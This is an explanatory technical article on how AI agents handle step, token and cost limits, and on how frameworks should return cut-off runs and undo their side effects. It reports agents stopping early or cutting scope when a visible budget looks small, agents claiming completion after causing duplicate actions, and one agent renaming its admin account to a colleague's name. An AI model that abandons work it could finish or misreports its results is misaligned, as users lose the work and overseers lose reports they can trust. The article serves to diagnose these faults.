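Knowing the remaining budget is harder to use when several tasks share it, because effort on one task leaves less for the others. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at a time with a shared budget. Each set had three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without labels. In the version with tools, the framework showed the agent how many actions it had used and how many remained. The total was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

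Wang and colleagues also ran each problem alone at several budget levels. They used those runs to calculate, in hindsight, which division of the shared budget would have solved the most problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of six, averaged over mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning.

| Model | Solved, 20% budget | Best division | Solved, 80% budget | Best division |
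|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Hy-3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

An agent can't be expected to match the best division of the budget, because that depends on success rates it can't know in advance. Still, some agents came much closer than others. Hy-3 solved slightly fewer problems with four times the budget.

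Agents missed problems for different reasons under the two budgets. Under the tight budget, the most common reason for four of the six models was having spent their actions on other problems. Under the looser one, the most common reason for four models was abandoning a problem after making some progress. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they observed during a run, while the other four models did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs. Wang and colleagues didn't test hiding the balance from the agent, so the benchmark can't show whether seeing it helped, but it does show that a visible balance alone doesn't make an agent divide its effort well.

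A simple rule in the framework recovered some of the loss. Under the tight budget, it made the agent try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. The rule raised all three tested models' scores on programming problems, for example from 2.6 to 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Results in the other two subjects were mixed, and Hy-3's score on abstract reasoning fell from 1.2 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule works when a brief attempt gives useful feedback, as compiling and testing a program does.

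### Asking the agent whether it can still finish

To use its remaining budget well, an agent also has to estimate how much the rest of the task will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require several searches, software repairs from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

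The researchers first recorded complete runs. Then, for every step except the last, they replayed the run up to that step, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it either to give a range for how much more it would use or to declare the task impossible. Because the runs were already over, the answers couldn't affect them.

The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On successful runs, the best model's estimated range contained the true cost about half the time in the warehouse and 44% of the time on SWE-bench. On runs that would fail, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

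Even so, the answers were useful for stopping runs early. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the framework had ended each run when the model first answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per check on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
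| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings seem large for models that recognise failure so late. One reason may be that a single "impossible" ends the run, even if the model would have changed its answer at the next step. The savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on the search questions, where most runs were short.

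A live system would save less, because the figures leave out the compute used to ask the question at every step. In a long run, the model also has more chances to wrongly answer "impossible". A developer could reduce both problems by asking only every ten steps, or by requiring two "impossible" answers in a row, though Lin and colleagues didn't test either. The hard limit is still necessary, because at least 42% of each model's failed runs never triggered the rule.

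Fine-tuning on Sokoban raised a small model's accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimates of how much more of the budget the run would use improved less, and still missed the true value about half the time. Skill learned in one environment carried over poorly to another.

### When a visible limit makes an agent stop early

An agent that knows its limit may also stop too soon. The clearest reports concern the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process in one request. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its servers began sending the model the size of its window at the start and, after each tool call, the number of tokens left. Anthropic's documentation from early 2026 compares a model without this information to a contestant in a cooking show with no clock. Anthropic had trained the model to use the count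 to keep working until the very end.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported a different effect in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to be near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, while giving very precise figures.

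Instructions against wrapping up early worked only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition had more success when it turned on a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, after which the model worked normally. This is good evidence that the apparent limit caused the early stopping, because the model and the usable space stayed the same. Cognition published no success rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

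Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own long-running coding agent. Condensing the conversation wasn't enough to stop it, so the developers had the framework start a fresh agent with an empty conversation and a written handoff. When they later ran the agent on Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had largely disappeared. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" on the newer model.

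That comparison doesn't show that Opus 4.5 handles a visible limit better. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the automatic countdown. Opus 4.5 may have stopped wrapping up early because it was a better model, because it had no countdown, or both.

### Token budgets for current Claude models

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta setting that developers can turn on for a particular task. It gives Claude a number of tokens for everything it does in response to one user message, and the server updates a countdown of the remaining tokens as Claude works. Most recent models support the setting, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but it isn't available in Claude Code or Claude Managed Agents.

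The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it to complete an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt than to finish. It also can't replace a money cap, because it counts text only once, even if the text is sent again in later requests. In the earlier cost example, a 100-step run would use about 200,000 tokens of its task budget while sending 10.9 million input tokens.

Claude can stop early if the developer and the server both subtract the tokens it has used. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens and Claude has used 5,000. If the developer resends the full conversation and also sets the remaining budget to 95,000, the server subtracts the same 5,000 tokens again, and Claude receives a balance of about 90,000. The error grows with every request. Changing the number also prevents the provider from reusing cached text that contains it. Developers who resend the whole conversation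 can avoid both problems by setting the total once and letting the server do the subtraction.

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that Claude might refuse a task, greatly reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result if the budget was clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. That version covered Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so models much newer than Sonnet 4.5 still did less work under a small visible budget. Some of this is intended, since an agent with too few tokens should reduce the scope of its work, but it is a fault when the agent had enough budget to finish.

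Anthropic recommends choosing a budget by measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without one and starting at the 99th percentile. That is enough for nearly all tasks, and the developer can then lower the budget and watch for agents that stop early. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers not to show that model a count of its remaining tokens. If the framework has to show one, the developer should add that plenty of context remains and that the model should keep working. This reassurance is safe only when it is true, because an agent that acts on it when close to a real limit will keep working until it is cut off.

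The evidence for the latest models is less direct. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "finishing long tasks" as a topic that needs specific guidance for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and early stopping in long agent prompts as one for Haiku 5.5. Neither entry gives a visible limit as the cause, and agents also stop early for other reasons, such as relying on a weak test. Anthropic hasn't published how often any of these models stop early with and without a countdown.

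A developer can measure the countdown's effect by running the same tasks with and without it, under the same hard limit. If the agent fails more often with the countdown and has plenty of budget left when it stops, the countdown is probably making it stop too soon. The developer can then raise the visible budget or hide it.

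## What the framework does when a limit is reached

Suppose an agent has to check 40 invoices for duplicates before a company pays them, but it reaches its step limit after checking 30. The framework then has to return something to the caller, the program that started the run. What the framework returns determines whether the caller knows that ten invoices remain unchecked, and whether it has the results for the other 30.

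| Response | What the caller receives | What the caller loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an error | an exception that names the limit | the return value, and all the work unless something saved it |
| Return a fixed message | a sentence the developer wrote in advance | any account of this particular run |
| Force a last answer | text the model writes without using tools | often, any sign that the run was incomplete |
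| Submit the work as it stands | files or a code patch | the agent's judgment that the work was ready |
| Pause for a person | a saved run that can continue | time, and the rest of the work if nobody responds |

### LangGraph's error and what it leaves behind

LangGraph raises `GraphRecursionError` when a run exceeds its limit. This should be rare under the Python default, which LangChain lists as 10,007 rounds since version 1.1.4, though it gives 1,000 in its other documentation. Developers who set a lower limit have to plan for the error. A call to `invoke()` that ends this way returns no partial state, which was the main worry of nirgi, a user on LangChain's forum.

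The error does not destroy saved work if the graph has a checkpointer, the component that saves checkpoints. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, such a graph stores a snapshot after every round. Even the `"exit"` setting, which saves least often, stores the state when a run ends with an error. To continue after an error, the developer calls the graph with the same thread ID and an empty input. Some posts claim that saved work is lost. Devare, in *How to fix LangGraph GraphRecursionError without losing your checkpointed state*, writes that the error "wipes your checkpointed state" and offers his own tool as the remedy.

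Work can disappear for other reasons. A graph without a checkpointer saves nothing, and a checkpointer that keeps its snapshots in memory loses them when the process exits. With the `"exit"` setting, a process that crashes mid-run loses everything since the run began. Someone whose server went down along with the agent could mistake any of these for a wipe.

A program can also waste a saved run by resuming it incorrectly. If the program sends the original request again instead of an empty input, LangGraph adds the request to the saved state and starts from the graph's entry point. The program can check whether a run is unfinished by reading the snapshot's `next` field, which lists the nodes due to run and is empty when the graph is complete.

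Krish Naik's lesson errs in the other direction by claiming that "nothing is left half applied" after the error. Each snapshot contains only complete rounds, but a round can end partway through a task, and any changes the tools made to files remain.

### Ending a LangGraph run before the error

In Python, a graph can avoid the error by checking how many rounds remain. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* uses a value called `RemainingSteps`, which LangGraph updates during the run. The graph alternates between a decision node and an action node, and a routing function chooses what comes next:

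```
after each decision:
    if 2 rounds or fewer remain:      stop and return the state
    if the agent chose to finish:     stop and return the state
    otherwise:                        run the action node
```

The threshold is 2 because an action always leads back to a decision, so one more action needs two more rounds. When the rounds run out, the caller receives the last state and no exception. A finished run returns the same kind of result, so the caller can't tell the two apart. A closing node that writes the end reason into the state would fix this, but it would use a round itself, so the threshold would have to rise to 3.

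LangChain's separate limits on model calls and tool calls can also end a run without an error when set to `exitBehavior: "end"`. In nirgi's thread, pawel-twardziak recommends this setting. He says an advantage of a similar guard based on elapsed time is that downstream programs "still see a completed run". This keeps those programs from crashing but hides the cut-off.

The data may be incomplete too. In one code comment, he writes that structured output will be present after such an ending, but elsewhere he explains that the agent writes this output only on its final model turn. A run that stops early never reaches that turn, so a program should check that the output exists before using it.

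He also suggests streaming, in which LangGraph sends the caller the full state after each round. A caller that keeps the latest copy still has all the messages when the error arrives.

When one agent calls another as a helper, the helper's limit error can crash the main agent. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs*, a developer asked how to prevent this. One way is to call the helper from inside an ordinary node, catch the exception there, and return a record of why the helper stopped and what it completed. The main agent can then adjust the task. If it receives only a failure notice, it may start the same helper again under the same limit.

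### The OpenAI Agents SDK

OpenAI's SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that neither the final output nor the last tool result was available afterwards, although the agent had apparently completed some of the work. The developer caught the exception and retried once, but got the same exception. If the retry began from the original request with the same limit, it would have repeated the work and stopped at about the same point.

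The SDK now has several ways to recover that work. Since 2025, the exception has had a `run_data` attribute, which holds the messages and tool results from the run. A developer can also use `Runner.run_streamed()` and save each tool result as it arrives, which works even if the program crashes before handling the exception.

A developer who doesn't want an exception can register an error handler for the turn limit. In OpenAI's example, the handler returns the message "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." The program then prints this message from `result.final_output`, which normally holds the agent's answer. A person will understand the message, but a program that stores every final output in a database would save it as an answer. The handler should therefore also record why the run ended, somewhere the program checks.

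The setting `include_in_history=False` keeps the fixed message out of the conversation history, where the model would otherwise receive it on the next request as if the agent had written it. According to OpenAI's documentation of February 2026, such a handler covers only the turn limit error. A tool that exceeds its time limit can raise a different exception, `ToolTimeoutError`, which the developer has to catch separately.

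### Separate result types in the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK ends each run with a result message whose `subtype` field shows why the run ended. It is `success` after a normal finish, `error_max_turns` at the turn limit and `error_max_budget_usd` at the spending limit. Other values cover execution errors and structured output that never passed validation.

Only a `success` message contains the `result` field, which holds the final text. If a run is cut off, a program that reads `result` without checking for a cut-off finds nothing rather than a plausible answer. The caller can still recover text from the run, because the SDK sends each of the model's replies as it arrives. Every result message also includes the cost, the number of turns and a session ID that the developer can use to resume the run under a higher limit.

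Anthropic warns that a single call to `query()` delivers the error result and then raises an exception. A program should save the session ID as soon as the result message arrives, since code after the loop won't run unless the program catches the exception. If the developer instead keeps a session open for streaming input, the session still accepts messages after reaching the limit.

As with any finish action, `success` means only that Claude ended the run normally, not that the work is correct.

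### Forcing one last answer

Some frameworks call the model once more at the limit and ask it to answer without tools. The 2025 version of smolagents sends the model the agent's record, explains that the agent got stuck, and asks for an answer to the original task. CrewAI's 2025 code tells the model to stop using tools and give its best final answer. LangChain's `AgentExecutor`, which LangChain now classes as legacy, let developers choose between `force`, which returned a fixed sentence about the iteration or time limit, and `generate`, which asked the model for a last answer.

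Forcing a final answer when the agent reaches its limit can preserve useful work. An agent that has read 30 sources can often answer a question about them, even if it planned to read ten more. But the answer may be a guess. In Zhang and colleagues' search test, about 60% of Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were wrong.

The caller may mistake a summary of unfinished work for a finished result. By default, smolagents returns only the answer text, as it does after a normal finish. Setting `return_full_result=True` adds a `state` field, which is `max_steps_error` if the run hit the step limit. CrewAI passes the forced answer on as an ordinary final answer, and in a group of agents, the next agent may build on it.

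Asking the model to mention what is missing helps, but the model may leave something out, and a program can't reliably find a caveat in a paragraph of text. The framework should therefore also record in a separate field that it forced the answer.

A forced answer also costs money. In the earlier cost example, one more request after step 100 would cost about $0.63 without caching. The framework therefore has to stop the normal steps while there is still enough budget left for that request.

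### Submitting the work as it stands

A coding agent's work is in its files, so the framework can collect it without calling the model again. When a run reaches its cost limit, the 2025 version of SWE-agent, a coding agent from Princeton researchers, extracts the changes made so far and submits them as a patch. It records the end as `submitted (exit_cost)`, which shows both that a patch exists and that the cost limit ended the run.

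This recovers correct code from agents that were still checking it. Cim and colleagues found that coding agents often reach a correct version long before they stop. But the patch may instead contain only half of a change, such as a renamed function that the rest of the program still calls by its old name. The caller should run the project's tests before merging the patch, and treat it as a draft even if the tests pass.

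In 2025, mini-SWE-agent, from the same group as SWE-agent, returned an empty patch when it reached its limit. If an agent made a correct fix at step 30 and the limit ended the run at step 50, SWE-agent would return the fix, but mini-SWE-agent would return nothing.

### One cut-off run, returned three ways

In the invoice example, suppose the agent checks one invoice per step and finds that numbers 12 and 27 are duplicates before the cap stops it at step 30. A payment program then uses the result and pays every invoice the agent hasn't flagged.

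| What the framework returns | What the payment program does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An error: "step cap reached" | pays nothing and starts the check again | the new run also stops at invoice 30 |
| A forced answer: "I found two duplicates, invoices 12 and 27." | pays the other 38 | the company pays ten unchecked invoices |
| A partial result with an end reason | pays 28, holds the two duplicates, and starts a run for the last ten | the agent checks all 40 |

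The forced answer is true, which makes the mistake hard to notice. Nothing in the sentence shows that the agent never reached invoices 31 to 40. The partial result avoids this by stating what the run covered:

```
end_reason:   step cap reached
checked:      invoices 1 to 30
duplicates:   invoices 12 and 27
not checked:  invoices 31 to 40
run_id:       1842
```

The framework should build the list of checked invoices from its record of tool calls, because the model may miscount. The payment program also has to read the end reason. If it looks only at `duplicates`, it will pay the same 38 invoices as before. Raising an exception is safer when a program might ignore the end reason, because the exception stops the program unless its code handles it.

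Returning partial results works well when a task divides into independent pieces. If an agent has checked thirty of forty invoices when it reaches the limit, the caller can still use those thirty. A database migration that stops three quarters of the way through may be worse than no migration at all, and in that case an error and a saved state are more useful to the caller than the unfinished output.

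### Pausing so that a person can extend the run

A framework can also stop at the limit, save the run and let a person decide whether to continue. Avilla's research agent reached its budget before it had begun its report, but it could finish without starting over because its session was still available.

In LangGraph, the developer can build a pause into the graph with `interrupt()`, which saves the state and waits for an answer. The request for more steps should have its own node, because LangGraph reruns the whole node when the answer arrives.

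A request to extend the run should include enough information for the person to decide. "Step limit reached. Continue?" is easy to approve without thinking. For the invoice run, a better request would include that the agent has checked 30 of 40 invoices in 30 steps and needs about ten more steps. If the agent had spent its last 15 steps on the same unreadable invoice, the request should include that, because an extension would probably waste more steps.

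Pausing works only if someone responds. For a job that runs overnight, the developer can set a deadline after which the framework returns the partial result. The number of extensions also needs a limit, since each resumed run may get a fresh allowance of steps.

### Recording one end reason per run

Joshi proposes that every agent framework record exactly one end reason for each run. The framework should also tell the user why a run ended if it didn't finish normally, and store and display exactly one closing message.

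Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example list of end reasons in *AGIBenchmark*. They ran 15 open-weight models on 24 simulated office, personal and technical tasks, some under several conditions, and used a fixed rule to assign one reason to each of the 1,080 runs.

| End reason | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| `submitted` | the agent called `finish` | 823 |
| `text_reply_no_tool_call` | the last reply was text without a tool call | 165 |
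| `stuck_detected` | a detector found repeated actions or errors | 35 |
| `budget_episode_output` | the run used up its output tokens | 23 |
| `output_truncated_no_action` | the output limit cut off a reply before any action | 12 |
| `budget_requests` | the run reached its limit on model calls | 11 |
| `tool_call_parse_error` | the server couldn't read the model's tool call | 11 |
| `budget_tool_calls`, `wall_clock`, `request_timeout` | the run reached a limit on tool calls or time | 0 |

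The list has separate reasons for infrastructure faults, such as a server error, and for exceptions in the benchmark's own code. It also includes `unclassified`, so a run that ends in an unforeseen way still gets a reason and isn't mistaken for a finished one.

An end reason doesn't show whether the work is correct. The models reached the goal in 307 of the 1,080 runs, so at least 516 of the 823 submitted runs failed. The record therefore needs another field for the result of any check on the work.

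The same end reason can also have different causes. A small Nemotron model ended 64 runs with text and no tool call, and each time the text was an attempted tool call in a format that the software didn't recognise. Two other models also ended runs without a tool call, but they had written ordinary text. Storing the last reply with the end reason lets a developer tell a formatting fault from an agent that stopped too soon.

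The simplest way to follow Joshi's rule is to send every ending through one function:

```
def end_run(run, reason):
    if run.end_reason is not None:  return
    run.end_reason = reason
    save(run)
```

The second line makes the function keep the first end reason it receives and ignore any other, for example when a run uses up its budget on its last permitted step. If a person resumes the run later, the continuation is a new run with its own end reason and a link to the old one.

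Joshi lists several ways a framework can break the rule. It may handle an error in one part of the program and then store the run as "completed". If a connection closes in the middle of a reply, the framework may save the partial answer as a complete one. This happened in Crewroom, which failed Joshi's checklist item on endings even though it had passed earlier tests of the rule. He recommends listing every exit in the code with a script, then simulating each one and checking that it produces one record with the right reason.

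### How benchmarks score cut-off runs

Benchmark designers, like the developers of a calling program, have to decide how to treat a run that was cut off. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, fails in 20 and reaches a limit in 30. If the benchmark counts the cut-off runs as failures, the score is 50%. If it leaves them out, the score is 50 out of 70, or 71%, and it rises the more often the agent runs out of steps on hard tasks.

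*AGIBenchmark* keeps every cut-off run in the total and scores it from the final state of the simulated systems. An agent that reaches the goal but runs out of steps before calling `finish` still gets credit, and one that leaves the work incomplete fails. When an infrastructure fault affects a run, however, Zhu and colleagues repeat it once. If it still can't be scored, they report the overall success rate twice, counting the run first as a failure and then as a success. With 50 successes and 5 unscorable runs out of 100, the range would be 50% to 55%.

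A limit that is too low can make a capable model score poorly. Before the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that their output limits were cutting off successful work by models that reason at length, so they raised the limits. In the final results, only 34 of the 1,080 runs ended at a limit on model calls or total output, so these limits probably had little effect on the scores.

A faulty task can also exaggerate how often agents fail. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed some of the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. In four tasks from a benchmark called GAIA2, the grading program waited for events that their version of the simulation never produced, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. When all the models reach the limit on the same task, the task needs checking before anyone blames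 the agents.

Partial credit gives more information about long tasks than a pass-or-fail score. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a benchmark that divides each task into weighted subtasks, scores each from 0 to 1, and counts the task as passed if the weighted total is at least 0.95. A run that completes three of four equal subtasks before a cut-off doesn't pass, but it gets 0.75, while a run that did nothing gets 0. Averages can still hide failure, because an agent could average 0.75 without finishing a single task. Subtasks also need to be chosen so that agents get credit for doing work. In *AGIBenchmark*, the Nemotron model reached no goals under normal conditions but got a perfect score for following the rules, because an agent that does almost nothing breaks no rules.

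Scores are comparable only under the same limits. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, asked the makers of the OB-1 agent to resubmit its scores with the correct time limits. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OB-1 then returned to first place, so the incorrect limits hadn't decided its rank, but nobody could have known that without the new runs. Anyone who publishes a score should also report the limits and how many runs ended for each reason.

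## Leaving files and outside systems safe when a run is cut off

When a limit ends a run, the framework stops calling the model but does not undo what the agent's tools have already done. Suppose the run ends while an agent is moving 500 customer records to a new database. The copying command may still be running in the background. It may have failed after 300 records, leaving the data split between two places. Or it may have finished just as the connection dropped, so the framework has no record that it worked. The right response is to wait in the first case, repair the data in the second, and do nothing in the third. A new run that starts the copy again could create duplicates in all three cases.

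### Commands that keep running after a stop

In November 2026, Joshi published tests of whether commands in Crewroom, his own agent program, stop when the run does. He started a 30-second command and pressed Ctrl+C after four seconds. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect in all three runs. Crewroom exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which normally means success.

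In another test, which he ran once, Joshi gave a command a 3-second time limit. Crewroom reported that the command had timed out, but it kept running, finished its side effect and held up the run for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still running one second after Crewroom exited, though he didn't measure how long they lasted.

These results come from one agent framework, which its author tested in a mode without a window, so they don't show how common the fault is. But if the command had been sending invoices, it would be marked "aborted" and the next run might send them all again. Crewroom handled being killed better than an orderly stop. When Joshi killed the whole program, the command also stopped in all three runs, and after the restart Crewroom reported to the model that the outcome was unknown.

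A step cap rarely interrupts a command, because the framework checks the cap between steps, but background commands can still keep running after the run ends. To prevent this, the framework can start each command in its own process group, a set of processes that the operating system can stop together. At the end of the run, the framework stops each group and waits for every process to exit before recording what happened. However, a program stopped while writing a file may leave it incomplete.

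### Calls with an unknown outcome

A framework can record its intention to make a call before making it, and record the result afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes three cases when such a log has no result for a call:

| What the framework knows | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| it never recorded an intention | the call never started |
| it recorded an intention and can prove it sent nothing | it can safely drop the call |
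| it may have begun sending the call | the outcome is unknown |

In the last case, the call may have succeeded even if it timed out or the process died. Joshi recommends giving the model a result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

Checking before repeating an action works if the outside service can already show the effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents on six simulated services, including billing and email. When a request had succeeded but its reply was lost, the six strongest models checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, the same models found nothing, sent it again, and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs.

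Li also proved that checking alone can't solve this problem. After a timeout, the request may be lost for good, or it may take effect after a long delay. Until it takes effect, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must resend it at some point. If a delayed request hasn't taken effect by then, the agent will resend that too, and the action will happen twice. Such an agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest a request can take, so that it can wait that long before checking. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got the actions right in 84% of runs, but each run took 50 simulated minutes on average.

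An idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with a request, avoids the wait because a service that supports keys carries out a request with a given key at most once. When Li made every simulated service accept keys for actions that weren't already safe to repeat, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again. The framework should therefore create the key and save it in the log before the first attempt, so that a later run can use the same one. It can't rely on the agent to notice a duplicate, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

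### Which actions can be undone

What a framework can do after a cut-off depends on the actions the agent has taken. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What can be done afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | reading a file, querying a database | nothing needed |
| Reversible | creating a file, setting a flag | apply the exact opposite |
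| Open to compensation | sending an email, booking a ticket | send a correction, or cancel and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | a settled payment, deleting the only copy of a file | no adequate remedy |

They call the harmless class "idempotent", though programmers usually use that word for any action that has no further effect when repeated.

How reversible an action is depends partly on the system. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. Creating a file can't be fully undone once another program has read it and acted on the contents. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model or planner can't remove these problems, because neither can unsend an email. The developer has to change the tools or the order of the work.

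For example, a delete tool can move files to a trash folder, and an email tool can save drafts until the agent has finished everything else. If the run is cut off, some drafts are left unsent, which is easier to fix than sent messages announcing work that never happened. Few systems offer much help with undoing an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

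### Sagas and compensating actions

Database researchers met a similar problem long before language models. A database transaction makes all of its changes or none of them, but a transaction that lasts for hours can block other users for just as long. In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and giving each a compensating action, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. The series then ends in one of two ways:

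```
completed:    T1, T2, ..., Tn
interrupted:  T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C1
```

Suppose an agent handles an order by reserving a kettle, charging the customer's card and booking a courier. If the run ends after the charge, the framework refunds the money and then cancels the reservation. It undoes the actions in reverse order because later ones may depend on earlier ones. The customer's statement still shows the charge and the refund, and another shopper may have found the kettle out of stock while it was reserved.

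A compensating action can also fail. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, treat it like any other action, with its own permissions and chance of an unknown outcome. If a refund request times out, the framework has to find out whether the money went back before it tries again. Compensating actions therefore need log entries and idempotency keys too.

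The model can't carry out compensating actions after a cut-off, because the framework has stopped calling it. The framework needs a list of them that it can work through without the model, and it can build one by saving the compensating action before each action that needs one. The list also protects data that existed before the run. If an agent added two items to a shopping cart, the saved action removes only those two, whereas emptying the cart would also remove anything the customer had already added.

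### Why restoring the conversation doesn't restore the world

Suppose an agent pays a refund at step 35 and the framework later restores a checkpoint from step 30. The refund is no longer in the conversation, but the customer still has the money, and the agent may well pay it again. Going back to an earlier checkpoint can therefore be more dangerous than continuing from the latest one. Before the agent resumes, the framework should add a message listing any side effects after the checkpoint.

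*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Claude made these judgements from the transcripts, and the runs failed for many reasons besides cut-offs, so the figures are only a rough guide.

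They also describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The account was still renamed when the run ended, and restoring the conversation would not have changed the name back.

What the framework must save also depends on what the interruption destroyed. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 72 matched pairs of runs after a temporary interruption. Agents recovered every time if they could resume the original call and never if they couldn't. When a process died and lost its working data, agents likewise always recovered with a copy stored outside that process and never without one. A developer who expects both kinds of failure needs both resumable calls and external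 copies of the working data.

### Example: a service left switched off

Suppose an agent has to stop a web service, change its database and start it again. Each action takes one step, and the run is capped at 50 steps. If the agent stops the service at step 50, the framework ends the run and the service stays off until someone notices. A cap of 49 would have left the service running with the old database, and a cap of 52 would have let the agent finish.

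Four remedies could prevent or repair this. The table shows the state of the service under each of them after three kinds of trouble.

| Remedy | Step cap reached | Framework process killed | Database change fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool for all three actions | running | off, if the tool dies too | running with the old database |
| Clean-up handler | running | off | running, perhaps with a damaged database |
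| Repeatable steps with a log | off until someone resumes | off until someone resumes | off until the change succeeds |
| Reserve rule | running, because the agent never stopped it | off | running, if the reserve is large enough |

**One tool.** The developer writes a single tool that carries out the whole sequence:

```
def update_database(change):
    stop(service)
    try:      run_in_transaction(change)
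    finally:  start(service)
```

The framework counts this as one tool call, so a step cap can't end the run partway through it. The transaction leaves the database either fully changed or unchanged, and the `finally` line restarts the service in both cases. That line doesn't run if the operating system kills the process. A time limit on the tool can also interrupt the call, so the limit has to be longer than the longest likely change takes. The developer must know the sequence in advance and must stop the agent from switching off the service with another command.

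A framework can use a clean-up handler to reverse temporary changes. Before the agent stops a service, the framework saves the instruction to restart it. When the run ends for any reason, the framework carries out all the saved instructions, starting with the most recent. It needs separate time and money for this because the run may have already used up its own limits.

The handler should first wait for running commands or stop them, because restarting the service during a database change could damage data. It also needs to check the database before restarting the service, since running on half-changed data can be worse than staying off. If the framework crashes or is killed, the handler never runs, but a separate program can carry out the handler's instructions if the framework has saved them to disk.

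**Repeatable steps with a log.** Each tool call states the result the agent wants:

```
make sure the service is stopped
make sure the database is at version 7
make sure the service is running
```

Each call checks the current state and acts only if necessary, so a new run can safely repeat the whole sequence. The log records the target version and how far the old run got. Some instructions have to be reworded, such as changing "raise the price by 10%" to "set the price to $110", because repeating the first would raise the price twice. This method works even after a crash if the log survives, but someone has to start the new run. If the old run hits its cap at midnight and nobody checks until 8 a.m., the service is off for eight hours.

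**A reserve rule.** The framework lets the agent begin the sequence only if enough steps remain to complete it and to recover from a failure:

```
start only if steps remaining >= L + R
```

*L* is the number of steps in the sequence, here 3. *R* is the number of recovery steps, which is 2 if recovery means restoring a backup and starting the service. In the worst case, the last of the three steps fails and the agent needs two more to recover, so it must have five steps left when it begins. Under a cap of 50, the latest safe start is step 46. At step 50 only one step remains, so the framework blocks the agent from stopping the service, and the agent can end the run by reporting that the update still has to be done.

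The model never receives the results of the last permitted step, so the developer should reserve one more step for the agent to confirm that a recovery worked. The recovery must then start no later than step 45. If the run has a money budget, the developer should also reserve the most that the reserved steps could cost.

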